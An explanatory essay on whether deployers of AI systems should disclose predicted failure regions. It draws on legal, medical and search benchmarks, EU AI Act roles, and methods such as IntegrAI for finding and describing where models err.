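# Should Deployers Tell Users Where an AI Model Is Likely to Fail?

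## What a map of predicted failures is, and who would receive it

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and most other AI assistants, can be reliable on one subject, language or type of case and often wrong on another. Testers can find part of this pattern before anyone relies on the model's answers. The companies, hospitals and law firms that offer these models to users usually warn them in general terms that AI makes mistakes. Whether they should also say where mistakes are likely is an open question. It matters most where people act on what they read, as in medicine, law and web search.

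Suppose a lawyer in Philadelphia is preparing a motion for the local trial court. She asks an AI research assistant how that court's judges have recently treated expert witnesses whom a party names too late. Suppose also that the assistant is reliable on decisions of appellate courts, which review trials, but weak on recent rulings of local trial courts. It gives her four paragraphs with links to appellate cases. The links work and the cases support the text, but the answer omits a March ruling in which one of the local court's judges excluded an expert witness who was named too late.

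Such a gap could simply reflect which decisions are available. State trial courts generally do not publish their decisions, according to Emory Libraries' *Case Law and Citators*. In Pennsylvania, the big commercial databases hold only a selection of them, and lawyers must get many of the rest from the court itself, according to Jenkins Law Library's *Pennsylvania Cases Trial Level*. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, separates errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, which a lawyer can look up, from errors of omission, such as a missed authority. Nothing in the answer points to what is missing, so even a careful reader can find it only by redoing the research.

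The notices on real products would not help her much. Thomson Reuters' *Use Deep Research*, the help page for an AI agent in the legal database Westlaw, warns that the tool "can occasionally produce inaccuracies" and that nobody should advise a client or write a brief based on its output without further research. Thomson Reuters' *Skill*, the help page for a related research assistant, lists limitations: a cap of five follow-up questions per chat, a reminder that responses "may contain errors", and advice to stick to discrete research questions. Neither page names a court, jurisdiction or period in which errors are more frequent. The advice is sound, but it amounts to "check everything", which is hard for the lawyer to do in one afternoon.

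A failure map would give her an entry like this (the figures are made up): *On questions about Pennsylvania trial court rulings from the past two years, the assistant missed a relevant ruling in 45 of 100 tests, compared with 4 of 100 for appellate questions. Search the court's own records as well.* She would then have some idea of where checking would help most.

Real models have had weak spots much like this one. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested four models from 2023 on more than 800,000 queries about American case law. Hallucinations, meaning fluent statements with no basis in fact, were rarest for the Supreme Court, more common for the federal appeals courts and most common for the district courts, where federal trials take place. Among Supreme Court cases, they were most common for the oldest and the newest. Among the appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which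 would have surprised a lawyer because that court has a reputation as the most influential of them.

The weak spots are different in newer results. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on research questions written by practising lawyers, and an answer passes only if it contains every required element. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 80% of the health-law questions and 23% of the family-law ones. The gap was much narrower for Gemini 4 Carbon, which passed 70% and 45%. Each area has only 20 to 30 questions, so these percentages are imprecise. Scores were close to the overall average on questions that depend on whether a rule is still good law, and well below it on questions that require reconciling conflicting authorities. The first kind is not quite a test of recent local rulings, but a warning about new law carried over from the 2023 results might now lead lawyers to check the wrong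 thing.

### Regions, maps and the people involved

A *failure region* is a describable group of inputs (a topic, a language, or a type of person, place or drug) on which a model errs clearly more often than it does overall. The group must be describable so that a user can recognise when a question falls inside it. A *failure map* is a set of failure regions with their descriptions and, where known, their error rates.

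A model may fail often in a region without failing every time, so a user who avoids the whole region also loses some correct answers. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) stress this about what they call failure patterns in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. A region can also be too broad to be useful. Their example is "complex problem solving", which might include many of a model's errors but also a great many of its successes. They judge a region by its coverage (its share of all the model's errors) and its error ratio (the number of wrong answers inside it divided by the number of right ones).

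A map of predicted failures applies to one model, at one date, on the kind of question the testers used. A map made with questions about one city may not hold for another. *Place Matters* (2025) reports a lower hallucination rate on legal questions about Los Angeles than about Sydney and suggests, without access to the training data, that the models may have seen more text about the larger jurisdiction's law.

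Three parties are involved in putting a map to use. The *developer* is the organisation that trains the model or builds the AI product. The *deployer*, such as a hospital, law firm or search company, uses the system or offers it to people. The *user*, who may be a professional or a layperson, reads the output and acts on it.

European law defines these roles a little differently, which affects who would be told about predicted failures. In the EU's AI Act, the developer is the "provider", and a deployer is any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a "personal non-professional activity" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Later amendments did not change either definition, as the marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows. Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, treats "authority" as the test. Under that test, a hospital that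 decides whether, when and how to use a diagnostic system is a deployer, but an individual who merely interacts with the system is not.

A patient in that hospital is therefore neither provider nor deployer. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2024)*, a review of the Act for healthcare (van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot, 2024), classes health professionals who use AI in their work as deployers, and a hospital that builds its own system as a provider. It describes patients as people affected by AI, with few individual rights under the Act. The Act requires providers to supply "instructions for use", which it defines as information for the deployer.

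So "tell the user" can mean two different audiences. A developer might inform a hospital that its scan reader is weak on images of small children, and the hospital might pass that on to its radiologists, all without a word to any parent. The two audiences can also do different things with the news. The radiologist can read those scans unaided. A parent can ask for a second opinion, or perhaps only worry. And the same parent who goes home and asks a chatbot about a drug dose is now a user in the full sense, with no professional in between. (The company that offers its own chatbot is a provider in the Act's terms. Here it counts as a deployer too, since it puts the system in front of people.)

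### What a failure map is not

Warnings, scores and explanations already surround many AI products, and it is easy to take one of them for a map.

A *general disclaimer*, such as "AI can make mistakes", applies equally to every output. It gives the lawyer no reason to check the trial-court answer more carefully than the appellate one.

A confidence score varies from answer to answer and usually comes from the model itself, whereas a map comes from somebody's tests of many answers. The two can disagree badly. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 10. On the basics of offer, acceptance and contract formation, the chatbots were right 80% to 100% of the time. On ten problems about a 2018 statute that made it much easier to get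 a court order enforcing a contract, accuracy fell to between 50% and 70%. That looks like a failure region, though ten problems is a small sample. Yet average stated confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4. Meta AI got 19 of the 60 problems wrong and rated its confidence at nine or ten on all 19. The prompt called for a definitive ruling in the voice of a senior judge, which may have raised the confidence ratings.

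Better scores are possible. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The models had to pick the holding (what a court decided) for which a judge had cited a case, but Demir had removed the right holding from the options in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions. The probability that the models gave to "none of these" separated those questions from the rest fairly well, at 0.73 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A map adds less when a deployer has scores this good, but people can still read it before they choose the tool.

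An explanation covers why the model gave a particular answer. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, a survey of what people mean by transparency, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) distinguish such explanations from disclosure of what a system can and cannot do, and note that rationales written by a model can contain hallucinations. Even an accurate explanation would not have helped the lawyer in Philadelphia, because the assistant could set out exactly how it got from the appellate cases to its conclusion and the March ruling would still be missing.

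Refusal goes further than any of these, since the user gets no answer at all. It suits regions where the user cannot check the answer and a wrong one does real damage. But refusal can also withhold answers to questions that have a correct option, as Demir's results show. When no listed holding was correct, six ordinary language models still picked one in 38% to 86% of cases. The most cautious decision model, Jev, did so in only 30%, but it also declined to answer 26% of the questions that did have a correct option, or about 950 of them. Each of the ordinary models declined fewer than 8%. A deployer that has found a failure region could also repair it or refer those questions to a human expert. Disclosure is an alternative to all of these, and it leaves the decision and the work of checking to the person who reads the answer.

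### Four forms of disclosure

The simplest form is a document that people can consult at any time, such as a system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests, abilities and limits) or a page in the product's help section. It costs little and can hold plenty of detail. But readers need different things from it, and Mei and colleagues caution that too much information can overload people and lower their trust.

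*Onboarding* is training before use, in which people practise on examples and learn where the model is strong and weak. Stringham and colleagues write that usually someone sorts a model's test answers into right and wrong, and a program then describes the groups of questions where errors cluster. Each description becomes a rule, such as "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable", which people try out on practice questions. People can remember only a limited number of rules. On one set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o had one group bad enough to teach by their standard, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo had five.

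A *case-level warning* appears only when the current query falls in a failure region. The lawyer would see it above the answer when she needs it, so she would not have to remember anything. This requires software that can recognise such queries as they arrive, and it is unclear how she would interpret answers without a warning.

In the fourth form, the developer notifies only the institution, such as a hospital or firm, which then changes its procedures, for example by keeping the tool away from certain cases or adding a second reader. New York's courts already act on a very coarse version of this idea. In their interim policy, Williams reports, they consider general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal writing and research by judges and court staff. Such a rule can protect people who never hear of it, but it leaves them unable to judge the matter for themselves.

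### Two questions for the evidence

The case for any of these forms depends partly on how people treat automated advice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, or to miss what the system did not flag. The lawyer shows it if she stops searching because the answer looks complete. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the model where it is more likely to be right than the alternative, and not elsewhere. Williams notes that researchers can measure this by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A warning that makes people doubt everything will help them catch more incorrect output, but they will also accept less of the correct output.

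It is easy to overlook how often the alternative to the model would fail. In a 2025 comparison by Vals AI, every AI product outscored the baseline lawyers, although surveys of the law in all fifty states were a weak category. Even where a model performs worst, it can do better than a tired associate would, and a warning that sends people back to their own judgement then does harm.

One question is whether telling people where a model is likely to fail improves what they do. Experiments can answer that, but each form of disclosure needs its own test, because a result about onboarding is weak evidence about a help page that hardly anyone opens. The other question is whether people are owed the information even if it changes nothing. A patient who could not read the scan any better might still have a claim to know that the software is weak on cases like hers, and measuring error rates will not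 settle whether she does. The American Bar Association already expects lawyers to understand the "capabilities and limitations" of their AI tools, but Williams found that the error rates they would need for particular legal tasks mostly do not exist.

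## Benchmarks and audits: where medical, legal and search systems go wrong

Lawyers mostly lack error rates for particular tasks, as Williams found, but doctors have many of them. Researchers have tested language models on thousands of exam questions, case reports and patients' queries, and many have published the scores by language, specialty or type of patient. Some of these studies use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Others are audits, in which researchers question a public product much as its customers would. In medicine, law and search, errors cluster in groups that a user could recognise, but the clusters often shift when the model changes.

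### Medicine: the language of the question

The widest performance gaps are between languages. *HealMed* (2026), a benchmark published in August, has 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages. Two bilingual medical experts checked every translation. On the 600 questions with a fixed answer, 14 models averaged 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. Their scores fell by 2 to 7 points in the other six languages.

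Those averages mix two very different groups of models. Five came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which run them on their own servers. Their accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu was only 1.9 to 5.5 points below their accuracy in the six languages with more digital text. The other nine are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and none of these averaged more than 60% in the three weaker languages. The scores on one part of the benchmark, 75 questions from Spanish health-profession exams, give an idea of the range:

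| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 91% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 60% | 55% |
| MedGemma-27B (tuned for medicine) | 91% | 60% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning switched on) | 92% | 65% | 24% |

A clinic that compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.4 in English would find that they perform about equally well, but in Zulu, Qwen3-32B does about as well as guessing. The label "low-resource language" is also too broad to serve as a failure region. *HealMed* classes Thai as low-resource, yet the models handled it about as well as Japanese or Chinese.

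*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) found the same split between models in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. It tested six models on 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, in both English and Hausa. Two Hausa speakers graded the answers against Nigeria's treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer down to −1 for a harmful one. Five small models, which can run offline on ordinary computers, averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. One of them answered many of the Hausa questions in Swahili. The sixth, a frontier model from Google, averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and gave no harmful answers in either language.

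Across the six models, sickle cell disease was the highest-scoring topic in English and the lowest-scoring in Hausa, so a list of weak topics based on the English results would have misled Hausa speakers. That result rests on very few questions, one of which used a Yoruba word that seems to have confused the models, and the whole study covers only 128 answers. The two graders also disagreed about what counts as harm, so Gabriel and colleagues give two figures for the share of harmful answers from the small models in Hausa, 38% on the first count and 25% after they had settled on a rule.

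The language gap has partly closed for the strongest models. In an older benchmark, *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 88% in English and 46% in Chinese. In *HealMed*, the newer Gemini 3 Flash came within four points of its English score on every set of Chinese exam questions. But in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported that Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu lagged in nearly all of the 56 models they tested. They counted statistically detectable gaps, which may include small ones because the study had 32 million answers. One of the models they tested, o4-mini, later had one of the five smallest gaps in *HealMed*. *HealMed* has no questions in Wolof or Yoruba, so its encouraging results may not extend to those languages.

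A gap of a few points can also come from the test itself. When experts corrected the machine translations for *HealMed*, scores in Thai, Swahili and Zulu shifted by 4 to 6 points on average, about the size of the gap that remains for the best models. The figures for open-ended answers are even less reliable. In English, 10% of answers scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu, but another AI model did the scoring. Medical experts checked its scores only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and in Japanese their scores barely agreed with the model's.

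### Medicine: specialty and topic

Doctors would find it most natural to group results by specialty, but that grouping is less consistent across tests, and two from 2026 disagree about neurology. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,089 published case reports, releasing the history and images a step at a time. The models scored best in neurology, at 0.95 out of 2, and worst in radiology, at 0.65. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested eight models on clinical questions that fall outside the usual guidelines, and neurology was the worst specialty for seven of them. GPT-5.2 got 24% of the neurology questions right, compared with 73% in obstetrics and gynaecology. Every neurology score is a multiple of one seventeenth, which suggests that the specialty had only 17 questions.

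Radiology is more plausibly a weak spot. It was also the hardest specialty, together with nuclear medicine, for all but one of the open models in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), which used Spain's entrance exam for specialist training. Some patterns hold across models. *Hx2Dx* (2026) tested seven models on reaching a diagnosis through conversation, and the specialties ranked in broadly the same order for all of them. Pulmonology came last, with an average accuracy of 27%, against about 36% for infectious diseases, oncology and haematology. Yet the strongest model scored above 42% in every specialty, higher than the group's average in any of those three. A warning about pulmonology based on the average would therefore understate this model's accuracy.

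Updates can also change where a model fails. *PhysicianBench* (2026) sets AI agents 100 tasks that involve reading patient records, ordering tests and writing up plans. Between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 4.7, released in April, success on immunology and infectious disease tasks fell from 39% to 22%, while success in cardiology rose from 28% to 39%. If those changes are real, a hospital's list of the model's weak areas would have gone out of date in two months. They may not be, because the samples appear to be small. The cardiology scores are all multiples of one eighteenth, which fits six tasks run three times each, so the improvement comes to two extra successes in 18 runs.

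The kind of task had a steadier effect, and treatment planning was consistently the hardest. Excluding GPT-5.5, which led overall, the best model scored 24% on treatment planning and 44% on diagnosis. A hospital could tell its doctors this in one sentence, and the advice might well still hold after the model is updated.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,756 cases from online forums where verified doctors reply. Across 38 models, scores tended to be higher in gastroenterology and emergency medicine and lower in dentistry, paediatric surgery and allergy. To see how far models fail on the same cases, Yan and colleagues compared the 100 worst cases for each of several leading models. The average overlap between two lists, measured as the cases on both divided by the cases on either, was 0.24, or about 39 shared cases. They take this low figure as a sign that each model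 has its own gaps. But two random lists would share only about four cases, so some cases are evidently hard for models in general.

The analysis of causes gives less support for warning users by topic. In 35% to 48% of the worst failures, the model had neglected the patient's circumstances, such as a second illness or a drug the patient could not take. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4.1 classified the failures. Such failures could occur in any specialty, so a useful warning would have to be about patients with complicated circumstances.

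Members of the public are more likely to think in terms of topics, such as diet or vaccines. In February 2025, an audit published in *BMJ Open* tested five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) with ten questions on each of five topics. Pairs of experts judged the 250 answers. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. Half the answers were problematic, and a fifth of all answers were highly problematic.

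On a standardised scale where higher is worse, CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives vaccines −2.57 and cancer −2.12, against +1.25 for stem cells, +3.74 for athletic performance and +4.35 for nutrition. Part of the reason may be that vaccines and cancer have a great deal of official guidance, while athletic performance and nutrition are full of commercial advice. The form of the question also mattered a great deal. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A product could tell users that asking whether a particular supplement is safe is a narrower question than asking for a list of the best ones, as easily as it could warn them about nutrition.

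The questions were deliberately weighted towards misinformation, so half is probably too high a figure for ordinary use. The chatbots tested are also nearly two years old. A later and much narrower test, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, asked four products about a wrist injury. Eight of 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, four from Copilot, four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. One injury is too little evidence to tell whether the nutrition gap has closed, but in this test the choice of product made more difference than any topic warning could.

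### Medicine: the patient

Measuring whether a model does worse for some groups of patients is harder, because models often change their answers when asked the same question again. Researchers usually take one case, alter only the patient's race, sex or circumstances, and count how often the answer changes. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, did this with 17 models and also measured how much each model's answers varied when the question was repeated unchanged. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient remained statistically significant after correction. Pain ratings stayed within one point out of ten. The results for opioids were less certain, because the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

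The choice of model affected the dose far more than the patient did. The same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% of answers from one set-up and 93% from another.

In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency triage (sorting patients by urgency), switching the patient's sex changed the urgency level in about 12% of cases for both DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, well over the 5% the researchers had allowed for random variation. With DeepSeek, those changes put women at a disadvantage about twice as often as men. With another of the five models, they put men at a disadvantage slightly more often. An earlier test by Omar and colleagues, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, covered nine models and 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often when the case described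 the patient as LGBTQIA+, even though the clinical facts were the same.

A patient's demographic group can therefore affect a model's answers, but only for certain decisions and certain models. These tests also count changed answers, and a changed answer is not always wrong. A hospital could warn its nurses that a triage tool tends to rank women too low, but it could not yet give them an error rate.

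### Law: from courts to kinds of question

The best-known measurements in law come from Stanford researchers and are now mainly of historical interest. *Large Legal Fictions* reported overall hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models answered from memory, without a case database. They hallucinated more about lower courts than higher ones and did better on famous cases than obscure ones. Performance also depended heavily on the kind of question, and most models did no better than chance when asked whether two cases agreed or conflicted.

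In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) then tested products that do search a legal database. They wrote just over 200 questions, including some about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law and some built on a false premise. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, against 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Access to the cases helped, but it also changed the typical error from citing a case that does not exist to citing a real case that does not support the claim. The second error is harder to spot because the lawyer has to read the case.

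In the newest results, the type of question and the area of law predict the quality of an answer better than the court does. The main evidence is Vals AI's 2026 benchmark, where scores differed widely between health law and family law and were low on conflicting authorities. The benchmark also suggests that agents that can search have mostly overcome the old weakness on recent changes in the law. Ordinary chatbots still have this weakness, and the three that John and colleagues tested in 2026 had trouble with a contract statute from 2018. Jurisdiction may still matter, since *Place Matters* found a difference between Los Angeles and Sydney, but the 2026 agents have not had a comparable test on local trial courts, which is what the lawyer in Philadelphia would need.

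### Search: products, sources and obscure names

AI search tools read web pages before they answer, so they can misread a page or credit the wrong one. The largest test of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and 20% of answers had major accuracy problems.

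The broadcasters found these problems in every language and country they covered. This contrasts sharply with medicine, although it may partly reflect the choice of languages, most of which are European and have large news industries. The rate of problems varied much more by product. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. Assistants also struggled with fast-changing facts, and some still named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025. Among the answers that the BBC judged, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in its first test, in December 2024, to 37% about six months later.

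*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), a study from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested sourcing alone. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools were wrong on more than 60% of 1,600 queries, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The task is unusual, since few people start with a paragraph and ask where it came from.

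Tests of health answers suggest that newer models still give bad references, but that how often they do so depends on the product and perhaps the topic. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share of invented references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided the problem on 70% of the questions by giving no specific references. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no invented links, though some real ones no longer worked. The chatbots in the *BMJ Open* audit also did best on vaccines.

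Fame is the best-studied predictor of how accurately models answer questions about people, places and works. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested models on about 14,000 factual questions, such as who directed a given film, and ranked the subjects by visits to their Wikipedia pages. Accuracy rose with popularity, and larger models improved mainly on the popular subjects. Letting models look things up helped a lot with obscure subjects but sometimes caused errors on famous ones, because misleading passages overrode what the models already knew. Current search products all look things up, so the gap between famous and obscure subjects has probably shrunk, but there may be few pages about an obscure person. Users can often tell that a name is obscure, so a warning about obscure subjects would be unusually easy to apply.

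### From a benchmark gap to real questions

A benchmark gap shows that a model did worse on one set of test questions than on another. Whether users would see the same gap depends first on how the testers chose the questions. Published case reports favour unusual illnesses, and the *BMJ Open* questions made mistakes more likely, so tests using either probably overstate how often a typical answer is wrong. The difference between topics could still hold for users, but only if the questions were equally hard on each topic. If the nutrition questions were more leading than the vaccine ones, some of the gap comes from how the questions were worded.

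Deployers also need to know how often questions fall in the weak area. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that 2% of a health chatbot's questions arrive in Zulu and that it gets 40% of those wrong, compared with 10% of the rest. The error ratio is then 40/60, or 0.67, in Zulu and 10/90, or 0.11, elsewhere. But out of 10,000 questions, 80 errors are in Zulu and 980 are not, so the region's coverage is under 8%. A warning would be useful to Zulu speakers but would do nothing about the other 92% of errors, and a deployer that published it should not let other users think that their own answers are free of errors.

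Many benchmarks present a tidy summary with all the relevant facts, whereas patients leave things out and add irrelevant details. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that clinical models are less accurate when patients describe their illness in their own words. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) kept the clinical facts the same and varied how the simulated patient spoke. Diagnostic accuracy fell substantially when the patient used broken language, and it also fell when the patient had a blue-collar occupation. The patient's mood made little difference. A model could therefore pass an exam in a language and still do badly with people who speak that language poorly, and few of them would realise that a warning about this applied to them.

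In *LiveMedBench*, 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases that appeared after their training data ended, though the largest drop was only 4 points. A benchmark published before a model was trained can hide this drop entirely, because the model may have seen the answers.

Studies of real questions avoid some of these problems but are much rarer. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) collected 14,000 questions in Nepali from about 9,000 users. Of the accurate answers, 84% had some other gap in usability or safety, and a map that recorded only accuracy would have marked those answers as successes.

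## Tests of methods that predict and describe failure regions

Testers who compare a model's results across languages, specialties or courts must choose the groups in advance, and the model's weak spots may not match those groups. A model might often get children's doses wrong in every specialty, and a paediatrics score would include only some of those errors. Several research teams have therefore built programs that search a model's graded answers for groups with many errors and then describe those groups in words. The programs find real weak spots, including in models from 2026, but their descriptions are less reliable and can become wrong when the model is updated.

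### From graded answers to a map

To make a failure map, a tester collects a large set of questions and the model's graded answers to them. The tester sorts the questions into groups, picks out the groups with unusually many errors, and describes each one in words. Finally, the tester checks the descriptions on questions that weren't used to write them.

Experts are expensive, so testers often use another AI model to grade responses, which introduces mistakes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), an automated grader and human graders agreed on 80% of responses, and the humans rejected about a fifth of the failures that the automated grader reported. If such mistakes are random, they only make the predicted failure regions less precise. But if the grader marks too many correct answers on one topic as failures, the results will show a failure region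 that does not exist. Testing each question only once may also miss failures that appear only when the model answers the same question many times.

The final check matters because a program that compares dozens of groups will find some with high error rates by luck. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find codes in linked tables. It got 65% of the questions wrong when the path to the code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. They had deliberately built this weakness into the test. Even so, the gap shrank from 67 percentage points in the half of the data they searched to 48 points in the half they had kept back, because the biggest gap in a long list is partly due to luck.

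The JANUS procedure shuffles the group labels at random to see how large a gap between groups chance alone can produce. It reports a pattern only if the real gap exceeds that threshold and is still at least ten points in the second half of the data. On samples from two public benchmarks, none of 48 candidate patterns passed, but the samples had only 150 and 115 questions, too few to rule out real weaknesses. In simulations with 150 questions, JANUS missed true gaps of 5 to 15 points at least 90% of the time, and a gap had to be about 36 points for JANUS to detect it 80% of the time. Standard statistical tests did about as well on the same data. A hospital that tries a model on 20 cases per specialty will therefore notice only the largest weaknesses.

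For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, testers can check a description of a failure by writing new tasks. *ProbeAgent* (2026) uses "sibling tasks", which keep the suspected trigger and change the subject, data or format. If an agent analysed some data correctly but never exported the spreadsheet, a sibling task might be to query a database and export the result in another format. A second failure would suggest that the description applies beyond the original task.

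### Coverage and error ratio

Most groups with extra errors are not worth a warning. To pick the ones that are, Stringham and colleagues use coverage and error ratio, which as formulas are:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the region}}{\text{all the model's wrong answers}}$$

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the region}}{\text{right answers in the region}}$$

Suppose, to use made-up figures, that a model answers 1,000 questions about medicines and gets 100 of them wrong. A tester is considering three overlapping regions:

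| Candidate region | Questions | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any question about a dose | 400 | 80 | 80% | 80/320 = 0.25 |
| Doses for children | 60 | 30 | 30% | 30/30 = 1 |
| Doses of one antibiotic for newborns | 5 | 4 | 4% | 4/1 = 4 |

Doses for children is the best entry to publish, because the alternatives are too broad or too narrow. A warning about all dose questions would cover most of the errors, but a pharmacist who followed it would lose 320 correct answers to avoid 80 wrong ones. A warning about one antibiotic in newborns would cover only 4% of the errors, and the pharmacist would have to remember dozens like it. The model is nearly always wrong on the antibiotic questions, but there are only five of them, too few to trust that result.

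The right cutoff depends on the stakes. Stringham and colleagues mostly use an error ratio of 0.5, meaning one answer in three is wrong, but suggest that one in four could be enough in medical diagnosis. A cutoff can also flag too much. In the mathematics part of MMLU, a set of exam questions, all five subjects met the cutoff for GPT-3.5-turbo, so they covered all of the errors. Flagging all five amounts to advising people not to use the model for mathematics.

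### How IntegrAI finds and describes a region

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, the best-known program for this work, which produces rules for training users. Besides the model's graded answers, IntegrAI needs people's unaided answers to the same questions and a record of when they chose to use the model's answer. It uses these data to find regions where people would do better to rely on the model or to ignore it, which are regions where the model and people differ in accuracy. If both fail equally often on a topic, a rule about whom to trust would not help, so IntegrAI is not designed to pick that topic out.

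The program first uses an embedding to turn each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples lie close together. For photographs, Mozannar and colleagues used an embedding that places pictures and text in the same space, so nearby examples should also fit similar descriptions.

A region in this space has a centre, a radius and a set of weights that stretch or shrink it in each direction. An example belongs to the region if its weighted distance from the centre is less than the radius. The program adjusts all three to find the region where following one piece of advice, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent the most mistakes compared with people's present habits. To keep the regions teachable, one test required each to hold between 1% and 10% of the data, and the same advice had to be the better choice for at least half of its examples. After fitting one region,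 the program looks for the next.

A language model then drafts a one-sentence description from 15 random examples inside the region and five outside it. The program searches for two counterexamples. These are the example outside the region that fits the description best and the example inside that fits it worst. It adds both to the lists and prompts the model for a new draft. For a region of photographs of empty highways at night, the first draft was "The highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather". It left out the absence of traffic because captions mention cars only when there are some. The search found a city street at night with many cars, and after two rounds the description specified an uncongested highway.

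Mozannar and colleagues tested the two halves of the program separately. To test the search, they simulated people and models with planted weak spots and measured how well IntegrAI's regions matched those spots, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. IntegrAI scored 0.41 on exam questions but only 0.06 and 0.08 on two sets of photographs. These scores matched or beat those of three rival methods, which suggests that the problem is hard.

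The test of IntegrAI's descriptions used regions defined by a single object, such as photographs with an apple in them, and measured how close each description came to the object's name. IntegrAI scored 66 to 68 out of 100, against 44 for an earlier method. Showing the language model some examples from outside the region helped a little, and in one case changed the description from "fruit" to "apple". The rounds of counterexamples made no clear difference. The score was 67 with none, 66 after five and 68 after ten.

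### Rediscovering known weak spots

Training with IntegrAI's rules had not made people more accurate on MMLU questions, and Stringham and colleagues wanted to know whether the descriptions were to blame. They needed data in which the weak spots were already known, and used 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with one of 49 skills. With the cutoff at 0.5, GPT-3.5-turbo's five weak skills held 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o's single one held 11.2%. (They set aside one skill with 0% accuracy as an outlier, though a user would presumably want to hear about it.)

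They then hid the labels and tested whether four methods could rediscover the weak skills, along with the weak subjects in parts of MMLU. Another AI model rated, from 1 to 5, how well each known weak spot matched the closest description a method had produced. Its ratings agreed well with a human's. Descriptions rated 4 generally had enough detail to teach from, while those rated 3 often left out something important and could mislead.

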